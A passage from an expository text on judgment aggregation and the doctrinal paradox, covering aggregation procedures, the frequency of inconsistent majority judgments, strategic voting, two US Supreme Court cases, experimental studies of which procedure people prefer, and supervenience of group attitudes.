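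The method of Camps and colleagues also follows the majority whenever the majority's judgments are consistent, but it resolves conflicts by raising the support for propositions that others imply. It starts with the share of members who accept each proposition and each negation. If some propositions together imply another, the method raises the implied one's support, if it is lower, to match that of the least supported proposition among them. It repeats this step until nothing changes, then accepts each proposition that has more support than its negation.

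In the committee, P and Q each have 5/7 support and together imply tenure, so support for tenure rises from 3/7 to 5/7. Refusing tenure has 4/7 support and, together with P, implies ¬Q, so support for ¬Q rises from 2/7 to 4/7. Support for ¬P rises in the same way. P, Q and tenure then each beat their negations by 5/7 to 4/7. The method violates independence, but it respects unanimity on every question as long as the members are consistent. In the workplace case, it rejects the pay sacrifice, as all three workers do, and leaves all three premises undecided, so its judgments can also be incomplete.

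### Supermajorities

Suppose instead that the committee accepts a proposition only if more than two thirds of its members do. P and Q each pass with five votes out of seven. Tenure gets three votes and its refusal gets four, so neither passes. The committee's judgments are consistent but incomplete. They are also not deductively closed, since the committee accepts that the teaching is good and that the research is good without accepting that both are.

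Such a rule can never produce a contradiction on this agenda, because its largest minimally inconsistent set has three members:

If every minimally inconsistent set in the agenda has at most three propositions, a group of consistent people that accepts only propositions with more than two-thirds support is always consistent.

To prove this, suppose the group accepts an inconsistent set of propositions. That set contains a minimally inconsistent subset of at most three propositions, and fewer than a third of the people reject each one. Even if nobody rejects more than one, the people who reject any of them make up less than the whole group. So at least one person accepts them all, which is impossible if everyone is consistent.

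If the largest minimally inconsistent set has *z* members, the same argument requires support above (*z* − 1)/*z*. Dietrich and List give the exact condition for a group of *n* people that requires at least *m* votes to accept a proposition. The group is always consistent if and only if

*m* > *n* − *n*/*z*.

Each consistent person rejects at least one proposition in an inconsistent set, so *n* people make at least *n* rejections. If every proposition in a set of *z* gets at least *m* votes, there are at most *z*(*n* − *m*) rejections. The group therefore cannot accept the whole set when *z*(*n* − *m*) < *n*, that is, when *m* > *n* − *n*/*z*. If this condition fails, everyone can reject one proposition while every proposition still gets *m* votes. For the committee, *n* − *n*/*z* is about 4.7, so requiring five votes guarantees consistency, but requiring four does not.

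List and Pettit originally based the threshold on the number of propositions up for a vote. The later result sets a much lower threshold for long agendas. For example, a group voting on a hundred propositions that conflict only in pairs or triples needs two-thirds support, rather than the original 99 per cent.

The drawback is stalemate. List suggests that bodies with a strong habit of consensus, such as the UN Security Council, may be willing to accept it. A tenure committee can hardly accept it, because if the lecturer's contract runs out while the committee suspends judgment, the university will have refused tenure without anyone deciding to.

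The committee could avoid this problem by also accepting whatever follows from the propositions that pass. It would then grant tenure, which only three members support. This procedure is consistent and deductively closed, but it gives up systematicity. If the group insists on closure, systematicity and respect for unanimity, only oligarchic rules remain, and these suspend judgment by default. If it also treats its members equally, this committee will reach no judgment on any of the three questions.

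### Authorities and straw votes

A group can also give up anonymity and adopt the judgments of one person, such as the chair. The lecturer then gets tenure if the chair is one of the three members who accept both premises, but not if the chair is one of the other four.

List and Pettit think it more realistic to give someone authority only when the majority judgments conflict. The chair would then decide which of the committee's three majorities to overrule. This gives up systematicity as well as anonymity, but it leaves most questions to the members. They compare such an authority to a company's directors, who are supposed to keep its positions coherent but can provoke a shareholder revolt if they go too far.

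List and Pettit later proposed a straw-vote procedure, in which the members themselves resolve any inconsistency. They vote on each question, check whether the results fit together, and reconsider their judgments if they do not. Our committee would have to grant tenure, withdraw its approval of the teaching, or withdraw its approval of the research. Three members already favor tenure, two already reject the teaching, and two already reject the research, so no option starts with a majority. Another vote might only reproduce the disagreement, so the members would have to persuade one another.

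Two committees with identical first votes could therefore reach different conclusions. The theorems assume that the members' initial judgments determine the group's, so the straw vote is not an aggregation rule in their sense. But it lets members respond to reasons that a voting rule cannot take into account. They might realize, for example, that they have been using different standards for good research.

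### When majority voting is safe

A group can keep majority voting if it gives up universal domain, which is reasonable if its members never disagree in the troublesome ways. Suppose the two members who accepted only Q lose confidence in the research too:

| | Members 1–3 | Members 4–5 | Members 6–7 | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Q | yes | no | no | no |
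| P ∧ Q | yes | no | no | no |

The majority judgments are now consistent. A profile is *unidimensionally aligned* if the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all to the left or all to the right of those who reject it. Here the line runs from the most lenient member to the strictest, and the majority judgments are exactly those of member 4, who stands in the middle. In other groups the line might run from left-wing to right-wing or from cautious to bold.

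The majority accepts exactly what the median member accepts because the supporters of each proposition are all at one end of the line. If they form a majority, they must include the median member. If the median member accepts a proposition, so does everyone on one side of her, and together they are a majority. Since her judgments are consistent, so are the majority's. With an even number of people, the majority accepts what the two people in the middle both accept, which is also consistent.

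The original committee cannot form such a line because three camps would each have to stand at an end, and a line has only two. The members who accept both premises would need an end because they alone accept P ∧ Q, those who accept only P because they alone reject Q, and those who accept only Q because they alone reject P. If any one camp were empty, the other two could line up, and majority voting would produce consistent judgments whatever their sizes.

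Alignment is sufficient for consistent majorities but not necessary. If four members accepted both premises, two accepted only P and one accepted only Q, the group would not be aligned, but a majority would still accept P, Q and tenure. List describes a more general condition, *value restriction*, which requires every minimally inconsistent set to contain two propositions that no member accepts together. Any two majorities share at least one member, so those two propositions cannot both win majorities, and the majority never accepts the whole set.

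Some political theorists hope that discussion will align people's opinions. People don't need to agree on the answers, only on what they disagree about. The lenient and strict members of the committee disagree on all three questions, but they would recognize one another as lenient or strict. List and Pettit are cautious about relying on discussion to bring views closer together, and cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on group polarization.

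### Accuracy

If there are facts about whether the lecturer's teaching and research are good enough, we can ask which procedure is more likely to get them right. In *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) base their answer on Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem applies when an odd number of voters, at least three, judge a question independently, and each has the same chance of being right, above 1/2 but below 1. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows.

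In Bovens and Rabinowicz's model, each member judges each premise correctly with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent across members and premises. Each premise is true with probability *q*, independently of the other. They first ask how often each procedure reaches the right conclusion for the right reasons. The premise-based procedure does so when a majority is right about the teaching and a majority, possibly a different one, is right about the research. The conclusion-based procedure requires a single majority whose members are right about both. Whenever such a majority exists, the premise-based procedure also succeeds, so it never does worse by this measure.

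For seven members with *p* = 0.6, their formulas give the premise-based procedure a 50 per cent chance of being right for the right reasons, against 22 per cent for the conclusion-based one. As the group grows, the first figure approaches 100 per cent, while the second approaches zero because each member has only a 0.36 chance of being right about both premises. The same happens for any *p* between 0.5 and about 0.71, above which *p*² exceeds 1/2.

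The comparison changes if only the verdict on tenure matters. A member who wrongly thinks that good teaching is poor and that poor research is good will still correctly vote against tenure. With seven members and *p* = 0.6, the chances of a correct verdict are:

| | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching and research both good | 50% | 22% |
| Only one of them good | 79% | 94% |
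| Neither good | 92% | 98% |
| Overall, if *q* = 0.5 | 75% | 77% |

The conclusion-based procedure is slightly better overall in this case. If members are right 70 per cent of the time, the premise-based procedure is better, by 88 per cent to 85. Bovens and Rabinowicz find the premise-based procedure more accurate for most values, but the conclusion-based procedure does better when there are few voters, their competence is low and the conclusion is unlikely to be true.

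The conclusion-based procedure has this advantage because it grants tenure less often. It is right more often when the lecturer does not deserve tenure, but it rejects 78 per cent of those who do. A university that considers rejecting a deserving lecturer the worse mistake should not choose a procedure by overall accuracy alone. Bovens and Rabinowicz leave open how serious the two mistakes are relative to each other.

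They also note that how much right reasons matter depends on one's theory of knowledge. If the committee knows something only when its true belief rests on correct reasons, the premise-based procedure is better. If a reliable method is enough for knowledge, the better procedure is the one that is right more often. The first standard seems more fitting for a court or a tenure committee, because people will challenge its reasons and later cases may rely on them.

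The percentages depend heavily on the assumption that members make mistakes independently. Members who read the same reference letters are likely to be misled together. The jury theorem still holds with a moderate amount of shared influence, but seven people who all defer to the same colleague are no more accurate than that colleague.

### Strategic voting

These figures also assume that members vote sincerely, which the premise-based procedure can discourage. In the contract case, judge 1 finds a contract but no breach, and so opposes liability. If she votes sincerely, the court holds the defendant liable. If she pretends to find no contract, that premise fails by two votes to one and the defendant wins. No single member of the tenure committee can change the result this way, because each premise passes by three votes. But the two members who accept only the teaching premise can together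 block tenure by voting against it too.

Voting on tenure alone offers no such opportunity, since voting against one's own view of tenure can only make the unwanted result more likely. Dietrich and List (2007) explain the difference in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* by showing that a rule prevents such manipulation exactly when it is independent and monotonic. The supermajority rule meets both requirements, as long as the group does not add the logical consequences of what it accepts. Majority voting meets them on aligned profiles. The sequential and distance-based rules are not independent, so they can be manipulated. Under the distance-based rule, a committee member who accepts only P can turn the decision into a tie by pretending to reject P too.

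Together with the canonical theorem, this result implies that only dictatorships are complete, consistent and immune to manipulation on a path-connected agenda, provided that every proposition that could be true or false can be accepted on some profiles and rejected on others. The committee's agenda becomes path-connected, as the court's did, if members also vote on the rule that links the premises to the conclusion. Dietrich and List compare their theorem to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that every non-dictatorial method of electing one of three or more candidates sometimes rewards insincere voting.

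Whether people manipulate a procedure when they can depends on what they want. Dietrich and List call members *outcome-oriented* if they care only about the group's judgment on the conclusion, and *reason-oriented* if they care only about its judgments on the premises. Reason-oriented members have no motive to misreport under the premise-based procedure, because a false vote on a premise can only move the group away from their own view of it. Some people want the group to reach a judgment different from their own. An oil company's owner may believe that emissions cause global warming but want an expert panel to deny it, because the panel's finding will determine her taxes. She would misreport her view even if the panel adopted whatever judgments she reported.

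If everyone is outcome-oriented, the two procedures produce the same verdict. Under the premise-based procedure, a member who opposes tenure can never lose by voting against both premises, and one who favours it can never lose by voting for both. If all seven vote this way, each premise gets the same three votes that tenure would have received in a direct vote, and the committee refuses tenure. Dietrich and List prove that the procedures also agree for any number of premises, whether the conclusion requires all of them or only one.

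The equivalence extends only to the verdict. The premise-based committee also declares that the lecturer is bad at both teaching and research, although five of its seven members believe the lecturer is good at teaching and five believe the same about research. When members are outcome-oriented, the premise-based procedure therefore only adds false reasons to the verdict. Supporters usually value the procedure because it makes a group explain itself, but this benefit depends on members caring about the explanation.

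### Computational cost

The procedures also differ in how much computation they require. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* measures this by how quickly the work grows with the size of the group and the agenda. Majority and supermajority rules only require counting votes, which is fast. The premise-based procedure also requires working out whether each conclusion is true given the accepted premises. This is fast too if the premises are the basic propositions from which all the others are built.

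The distance-based rule is much harder to compute. Finding the total distance for any one candidate is quick, but the number of candidates can double with every new basic proposition. Twenty independent propositions allow more than a million combinations of answers. One way to find the minimum distance is to ask repeatedly whether any consistent judgment set has a total distance of at most K, choosing K each time to halve the range of values left. For the tenure committee, the total cannot exceed 21, so five such questions are enough to find the minimum of 8.

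Each of these questions belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. The whole task is complete for the class Θ₂ᵖ, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in that class. Θ₂ᵖ contains the problems a computer could solve quickly if it could get instant answers to a small number of NP questions. The Kemeny rule in voting theory, which selects the ranking of candidates that disagrees least with the voters' rankings, is also complete for this class.

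Checking in advance whether majority voting on a given agenda could ever produce inconsistent results can be harder still, because one has to establish that the agenda has no minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. This can be very hard even when the votes themselves are easy to count.

The difficulty of computing a strategic vote might also protect a group from manipulation. If a member wants the group's whole judgment set to be as close as possible to her own, working out how to manipulate the premise-based procedure is NP-complete. But NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and an opponent of tenure can easily see that she should vote against the teaching. The distance-based rule is also easy to compute for a committee with only four judgment sets to compare. Computational difficulty matters for long agendas with many logical connections, such as those that groups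 of software agents may have to settle.

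## How often majority judgments are inconsistent

The impossibility theorems show that majority voting produces inconsistent group judgments for some combinations of individual judgments. How often this happens depends on how opinions are distributed among the group's members.

If three members judge P, Q and P ∧ Q, and each is independently equally likely to hold any of the four consistent judgment sets, then all 64 profiles are equally likely. The majority judgments are inconsistent only in the six profiles with the same pattern of votes as the contract case, so the probability of inconsistency is 6/64, or about 9.4 per cent.

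For larger groups a different count is easier. The majority contradicts itself when P and Q both pass but P ∧ Q fails. Whenever P ∧ Q passes, P and Q pass too, so

chance of inconsistency = chance that P and Q both pass − chance that P ∧ Q passes.

In a group of odd size, P and Q each pass half the time, independently of each other, so both pass a quarter of the time. The majority judgments are inconsistent when both pass but P ∧ Q fails. P ∧ Q passes less often because each member accepts it with probability 1/4. With three members, P and Q both pass on 16 of the 64 profiles, and P ∧ Q passes on 10 of those 16, so the chance of inconsistency is 6/64. In a large group P ∧ Q almost never passes, so the chance approaches 25 per cent.

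Now suppose that each member accepts each premise with probability *p*, independently of the other premise and of the other members. For three members the chance is 6*p*⁴(1 − *p*)², which never exceeds 13.2 per cent. For larger groups it depends much more on *p*:

| *p* | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 6% | 6% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
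| 0.6 | 12% | 40% | 96% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 13% | 38% | 58% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 14% | 0.2% | 0% |

In a large group, the share of members who accept each premise is close to *p*, and the share who accept both is close to *p*². If *p* is above 1/2 and *p*² is below 1/2, a majority accepts each premise but rejects the conjunction. The chance of inconsistency therefore approaches 100 per cent as the group grows if *p* is between 0.5 and √0.5 (about 0.707), and zero if *p* is outside that range. At √0.5 it approaches 50 per cent. With more premises, the upper limit of the range rises, to 0.79 for three premises and 0.93 for ten.

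List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, allows the four judgment sets to have any probabilities. As the group grows, the chance of inconsistency tends to certainty if each premise has a probability above 1/2 and their conjunction has one below 1/2, and to zero if any of these inequalities is reversed. Small differences in probability can therefore decide the limit. If members accept both premises with probability 0.26, only P or only Q with probability 0.25 each, and neither with probability 0.24, the limit is certainty. If the probabilities are 0.24 for both, 0.27 for only P, 0.25 for only Q and 0.24 for neither, the limit is zero. But convergence is slow when the premises' probabilities are this close to 1/2. With 31 members, the chances of inconsistency in the two cases are 29 and 24 per cent, so the limits are a poor guide to how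 often a committee's judgments are inconsistent.

List also reads *p* as competence, the probability that a member judges a premise correctly. If both premises are true and members are right between 50 and 70 per cent of the time, a large group will almost certainly contradict itself. Such competence seems common, so List concludes that the paradox is likely under plausible conditions. He contrasts it with Condorcet's voting cycles, which become rarer as a group grows if members are even slightly more likely to put the best option first. His result about the paradox requires both premises to be true. If one is false and members are better than random, a large group will reject that premise and stay consistent.

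### Correlated opinions

These calculations assume that a member's view of P is independent of her view of Q. If everyone who accepts one premise accepts the other, the majority judgments are always consistent. Weaker correlation can also prevent inconsistency. When each premise has 60 per cent support, a majority also accepts the conjunction if more than five sixths of the members who accept P accept Q.

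Inconsistency is more likely when members' judgments on the two premises are negatively correlated. If members accept both premises, only P, or only Q with probability 0.33 each, List finds a 22 per cent chance of inconsistency with three members and a 91 per cent chance with 31. This might describe a party whose members want to spend more on either defence or schools, but rarely on both.

Members' opinions can also be correlated with one another. *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005), the published version of List's analysis, also considers an *impartial anonymous culture*, in which every way of dividing the members among the judgment sets is equally likely, counting only how many members hold each set. Three members can be divided among four sets in 20 ways, and only one produces inconsistent majority judgments, so the chance of inconsistency falls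 from 9.4 to 5 per cent. In a large group, both premises still pass a quarter of the time, but in half of those cases more than half the members accept both premises, so the chance of inconsistency is 12.5 per cent instead of 25.

The anonymous assumption amounts to supposing that a common but unknown tendency shapes everyone's opinions. For any given tendency, the chance of inconsistency in a large group is usually near zero or one. Since the tendency is unknown, the overall chance of inconsistency is the probability that the tendency falls in the range where inconsistency is nearly certain.

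Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, drop the assumption that all members have the same probabilities. They imagine an adversary who assigns each member a set of probabilities from a fixed list, after which the members judge independently. As the group grows, the highest chance of inconsistency the adversary can achieve either is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, or stays above some fixed level. If every member accepts both premises with probability 0.64 or 0.7 and is equally likely to hold each of the other three judgment sets, the chance shrinks exponentially. If the adversary can make all four judgment sets equally likely, the chance does not vanish. The result covers any number of premises, any rule connecting them to the conclusion, and any fixed thresholds for acceptance. It requires independent errors, so it does not apply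 to jurors all misled by the same witness.

Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven (2014) find a much lower likelihood in *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision*. Each person in their model has a theory that rules out some possible worlds and leaves the rest open, and revises it by averaging it with the theories of people who hold similar views. The chance that one round of averaging leaves a person with no open worlds, and so with an inconsistent theory, is always below 2 per cent, and it falls as the number of issues or people grows. This difference probably arises largely because people in this model typically leave about half of the worlds open, whereas a judge who has to settle every question leaves only one open.

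### Rules that are almost always consistent

Another rule that decides each proposition separately might produce inconsistent judgments too rarely to matter. The impossibility theorems do not exclude this, because a rule fails their conditions if it gives an inconsistent result for even one profile of individual judgments.

Some rules rarely produce inconsistent judgments, but the obvious ones are useless. Suppose that 101 members are equally likely to hold each of the four judgment sets, and that the group accepts a proposition if more than two thirds of them do and otherwise accepts its negation. The group's judgments will be inconsistent on fewer than one profile in a million, but only because P and Q each hardly ever get two-thirds support, so the group rejects nearly everything.

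Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019), in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, prove that every almost consistent rule for this agenda is disappointing in one of two ways, if it treats the three propositions alike. Let *x* be the string of votes on P and *y* the string of votes on Q. The votes on P ∧ Q then form the string *x* ∧ *y*, which has a 1 wherever both *x* and *y* do. A rule *f* is an *AND-homomorphism* if

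*f*(*x* ∧ *y*) = *f*(*x*) ∧ *f*(*y*)

for all *x* and *y*. The only such rules are constants and the oligarchies that reject a proposition unless a fixed subgroup all accept it. An *approximate* AND-homomorphism satisfies the equation with probability at least 1 − ε when *x* and *y* are random. The theorem says:

For every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0, independent of group size, such that any rule satisfying the equation with probability at least 1 − ε gives the same verdict as some constant or oligarchic rule with probability at least 1 − δ.

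The proof fixes the votes on P and averages over random votes on Q. If *f* nearly respects conjunction, the average of *f*(*x* ∧ *y*) must be close to *f*(*x*) times the overall probability that *f* accepts. Filmus and colleagues show that a rule with this property depends almost entirely on a few members, which reduces the problem to finding the exact solutions for small groups.

Ilan Nehama proved an earlier version in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010), but its guarantee weakens as the group grows. As Filmus and colleagues state his result, the rule can differ from a constant or an oligarchy with probability of order (*n*ε)^(1/3). Ignoring a constant factor, guaranteeing 90 per cent agreement with such a rule in a group of a thousand would require an ε of one in a million. The newer theorem removes the dependence on *n*.

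Alekseev and Filmus (2025), in *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates*, extend the result to every yes-or-no agenda, and to members who are more likely to hold some judgment sets than others, as long as each set has some chance. Any propositionwise rule that is almost always consistent is close to one that is always consistent, though that rule may use a different function for each proposition. They show why different functions may be needed with the agenda P, Q and ¬(P ∧ Q) and a rule that gives two members all the power. If at most 60 per cent of the group accepts a proposition, it passes only if both of these members accept it. If more than 60 per cent accepts it, it passes if either does. With random opinions, P and Q each get about half the votes and ¬(P ∧ Q) gets about three quarters, so P and Q usually need both members' acceptance while ¬(P ∧ Q) needs only one's. Although the same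 rule applies to every proposition, it is in effect an oligarchy of two that treats the propositions differently according to their vote totals.

The extended theorem also explains the last row of the earlier table. At *p* = 0.8, a group of 101 almost never contradicts itself, but it accepts all three propositions almost every time, so majority voting is close to a constant rule. In a large group of independent members, majority voting on P, Q and P ∧ Q is almost always consistent only if the result on at least one premise is practically certain in advance.

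Gil Kalai and Elchanan Mossel proved similar theorems for rankings, which are approximate versions of Arrow's theorem. *Classification aggregation* (Filmus 2026) extends this work to sorting objects into categories when no category may be empty, as when a department assigns staff to duties and must cover every duty. Suppose a rule decides each object separately and almost always fills every category. Except when there are just two objects and two categories, the rule must either give nearly constant answers or be close to a dictatorship, possibly with the categories relabelled. Nearly constant answers remain possible even if the rule must follow unanimous opinions. A large group could use a fixed assignment except for objects on which everybody agrees, and if opinions were independent, complete agreement would be so rare that the fixed assignment would nearly always stand.

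These theorems are hard to apply to a committee of nine. The known proof of the general case requires an ε so small that its inverse grows like a tower of exponentials, and Alekseev and Filmus improve on this only for special agendas. The theorems also assume that members judge independently. When members are unidimensionally aligned, majority voting is always consistent, even though it is neither constant nor an oligarchy. A group therefore has a better chance of consistency if its members' disagreement is structured than if it adopts a more sophisticated propositionwise rule.

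### Two cases in the US Supreme Court

In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), the Supreme Court considered the murder conviction of Oreste Fulminante, who had confessed in prison to a fellow inmate. The inmate was a paid informant who had offered to protect him from other prisoners. Fulminante was entitled to a new trial if the confession was coerced and the error of admitting it was not harmless. Some justices thought that admitting a coerced confession could never count as harmless. The justices divided like this:

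| | Coerced? | Can such an error be harmless? | Harmless here? | New trial, on own views? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | yes |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | no |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | no |
| Souter | no | yes | gave no view | no |
| Majority | yes (5–4) | yes (5–4) | no (5–3) | no (5–4) |

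The majorities on the three issues imply a new trial, although only four justices supported one on their own views. Kennedy disagreed with the majority's finding of coercion, but he accepted it and voted for a new trial to give the Arizona court a clear mandate. Fulminante got his new trial, the result of the premise-based procedure, only because Kennedy chose to follow that procedure.

*National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater* (1949) went the other way. Congress had allowed citizens of the District of Columbia to sue citizens of the states in federal court, as citizens of different states can. The law was valid if the District counted as a state under Article III of the Constitution, or if Congress could use its Article I powers to extend the courts' jurisdiction.

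| | Is the District a state under Article III? | Does Article I suffice? | Law valid? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jackson, Black, Burton | no | yes | yes |
| Rutledge, Murphy | yes | no | yes |
| Vinson, Douglas, Frankfurter, Reed | no | no | no |
| Majority | no (7–2) | no (6–3) | yes (5–4) |

The Court upheld the law even though a majority rejected each of the two grounds for it. Nobody deferred to the majority on either ground, so the Court followed the conclusion-based procedure.

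Both cases show that the paradox can decide real disputes, but they don't show how common it is, because legal scholars discuss them for being paradoxical. If each of nine justices were equally likely to hold any of the four judgment sets, the majority judgments would be inconsistent in one in five cases with two premises. To compare this with the real rate, we would need to know the justices' views on every issue in every case, but justices often leave issues open, as Souter did.

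### Which procedure people prefer

The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon asked members of the public how a group should resolve the paradox. The first study, *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (Bonnefon 2007), described seven administrators deciding whether an employee had the right profile for a new position. Four thought she met the first criterion and four thought she met the second, but only two thought she met both. The 1,092 participants rated whether the administrators should vote on each criterion or on the whole profile.

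Bonnefon varied two features between participants. The position was either much coveted or one that nobody wanted, and the criteria were either compatible (young and trilingual) or harder to combine (young and experienced in managing teams). The share who preferred separate votes was:

| | Compatible criteria | Criteria hard to combine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unwanted position | 35% | 42% |
| Coveted position | 50% | 52% |

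Participants were more willing to vote on each criterion when this gave the employee something she would want. But perceived simplicity mattered much more, accounting for about 16 per cent of the variation in preferences, compared with 1.5 per cent for the desirability of the position and 0.5 per cent for the compatibility of the criteria. On average, participants found a single vote on the profile simpler, but the questionnaire always presented that procedure first, which may have favoured it.

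Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, then tested whether the same person would switch procedures. Each of 260 participants saw seven experts' judgments on whether an employee was competent and motivated. Four experts again accepted each claim, but only two accepted both. Participants later saw the same pattern with "incompetent" and "unmotivated". In the first version, 61 per cent endorsed the verdict reached by voting on each claim separately, and in the second, 45 per cent did. Another 244 people judged whether an employee was competent or motivated, where a single vote on the whole claim gives the favourable verdict. That verdict had 57 per cent support, and the corresponding unfavourable one had 44 per cent.

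Participants thus tended to prefer whichever procedure favoured the employee. Bonnefon suggests that they may have been trying to avoid the more serious mistake, such as wrongly calling a good worker incompetent, but the experiments do not show whether this was deliberate. Everyone saw the favourable version first, so order may also have affected their preferences. The participants were also outsiders who already knew the votes, unlike a committee choosing its rules in advance. The results suggest that a committee that chooses its procedure after seeing the votes will partly be choosing the verdict.

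People may also accept a decision more readily under one procedure than another. Bonnefon describes a 1991 experiment by Kameda in which people whose own verdict had lost agreed more with the group's decision if the group had discussed the elements of the case separately.

### Outside the courts

The best-known figure from outside the courts comes from a 1990 referendum in California. List cites a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of three related environmental proposals, two of which passed and one of which failed. Fewer than 6 per cent of the voters sampled had voted for that combination. The results were not contradictory, because nobody voted on the combination itself. If voters had also been asked whether it was the right one, a majority would presumably have said no, and the majority judgments would then have been inconsistent.

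The measured frequency of inconsistency depends heavily on the agenda. Suppose ten independent questions each pass with 60 per cent support. Only about 0.6 per cent of voters agree with all ten results. The majority judgments on these questions are consistent, but if the agenda also includes the claim that all ten results are right, a majority rejects that claim and the judgments become inconsistent. Researchers will therefore find inconsistency nearly everywhere if they include such compound claims, but may find none if they leave them out.

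Courts at least state the issues and publish their reasons. Company boards and party leaderships rarely write down which propositions their decisions commit them to, and they may hold the relevant votes months apart. A group that votes only on the premises or only on the conclusion leaves no record of its members' views on the other. Liu and Xia add that many of these decisions are infrequent, private and important, so few datasets exist. Experimenters can avoid these problems by giving volunteers or language models a fixed agenda and recording every judgment, but the frequency of inconsistency they find will depend on the agenda they chose.

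## How a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes

When majority judgments conflict, a group that wants consistent answers to all its questions must adopt at least one view that most of its members reject. Something other than the members' views on that question must then settle the group's view. In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit (2006) asked how a rational group's judgments depend on its members' judgments.

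They put the question in terms of supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* gives the usual definition, on which facts of one kind supervene on facts of another if no two possible worlds differ in the first without differing in the second. For example, the picture on a screen supervenes on the colours of its pixels because the picture cannot change unless a pixel changes colour.

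List and Pettit start from the idea that a group agent can act in much the way that an individual agent does. This capacity has to come from what the members contribute, so it must supervene on their contributions. That leaves open which of the members' judgments fix which of the group's. They compare two possibilities:

- *Propositionwise supervenience*: the group's judgment on a proposition cannot differ unless some member's judgment on that same proposition differs.
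- *Setwise supervenience*: the group's judgment on a proposition cannot differ unless some member's judgment on some proposition on the agenda differs.

Propositionwise supervenience implies setwise supervenience, but not the other way round. List and Pettit argue that the judgments of a rational group cannot in general supervene propositionwise, and so must supervene setwise. The members' judgments still determine the group's, so group agency is not mysterious. But a group can judge a question differently from its members.

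### Which kind the theorems exclude

Propositionwise supervenience is the same condition as independence. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* defines independence by comparing two profiles: if the same members accept a proposition in both, the group must accept it in both or in neither. If we treat the profiles as two possible worlds, this is a supervenience claim. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (2026) suggests reading aggregation functions generally in this way, so that the overall verdict cannot differ unless some of the verdicts that go into it do. Setwise supervenience therefore requires only that the group have some aggregation rule.

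The canonical theorem therefore shows that propositionwise supervenience fails in any group without a dictator if the agenda is path-connected and has the even-number negation property, and the aggregation rule satisfies universal domain, collective rationality and unanimity preservation. List and Pettit's original theorem does not establish this by itself, because it assumes systematicity, which is stronger than propositionwise supervenience.

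Propositionwise supervenience can hold without these assumptions, as it does under the unanimity rule for P, Q and P ∧ Q, under supermajority rules, and under majority voting among unidimensionally aligned members. List (2014) allows for such cases in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, and claims only that propositionwise supervenience is not generally compatible with *robust group rationality*, his term for universal domain and collective rationality together.

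No similar theorem could exclude setwise supervenience, because the premise-based procedure satisfies it and, with suitable premises, keeps the group consistent.

### Two groups with the same votes on the conclusion

Suppose that two groups of three use the premise-based procedure to judge P, Q and P ∧ Q:

| | P | Q | P ∧ Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First group, member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| First group, member 2 | yes | no | no |
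| First group, member 3 | no | yes | no |
| **First group's judgment** | yes | yes | yes |
| Second group, member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Second group, member 2 | no | no | no |
| Second group, member 3 | no | no | no |
| **Second group's judgment** | no | no | no |

In both groups, member 1 accepts P ∧ Q and the other two members reject it. But the first group accepts P ∧ Q because each premise passes by two votes to one, and the second group rejects it because each premise fails by two votes to one. So knowing how each member voted on P ∧ Q is not enough to determine whether the group accepts it.

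The pair shows that the premise-based procedure violates propositionwise supervenience, though the unanimity rule satisfies it on this small agenda. The theorem shows that, on any agenda with the two properties, every non-dictatorial rule that meets the other conditions has at least one such pair.

### What an observer can work out

The members' judgments still determine what each group thinks. Anyone who knows the procedure and how the members judge P and Q can compute the group's view of P ∧ Q by counting votes. But the members' views of P ∧ Q alone are not always enough to determine the group's view of it.

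Those views may still be good evidence. Suppose an observer knows that a group of three uses the premise-based procedure and that only member 1 accepts P ∧ Q. The other two can each reject it in three ways, by accepting only P, only Q or neither, so nine profiles fit what the observer knows. The group accepts P ∧ Q in the two profiles where one of these members accepts only P and the other only Q, and rejects it in the other seven. When the number of members who accept P ∧ Q is not exactly one, that number determines the group's judgment. If two or more members accept it, they form a majority for both premises. If nobody accepts it, each member accepts at most one premise, so the premises get at most three votes in total, and they need at least four for both to pass. An observer who always guessed that the group agreed with its majority on P ∧ Q would be right on 58 of the 64 profiles.

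The procedure determines how much an observer has to know about the members' attitudes to work out the group's. Under the premise-based procedure, the group's view of a premise P still depends only on its members' views of P, while its view of the conclusion depends on their views of all the premises. A group that votes in sequence settles its first question by the votes on that question alone. Under the distance-based rule, the group's judgment on any question can be affected by the votes on the others.

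In *How to Be a Redundant Realist*, Sylvan (2012) attributes to List and Pettit the stronger claim that group agents depend on their members so holistically that one cannot predict facts about the group from facts about the members. He argues that this does not follow from the fact that the group's beliefs depend on members' attitudes to other propositions. The paired groups support his argument, provided that the facts about the members include the procedure they use. This leaves open whether a group's attitudes are irreducible in some other sense.

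### Procedures, roles and earlier commitments

Setwise supervenience holds only when the aggregation rule is fixed. Two groups whose members have the same attitudes can hold opposite views if one group votes on the premises and the other on the conclusion.

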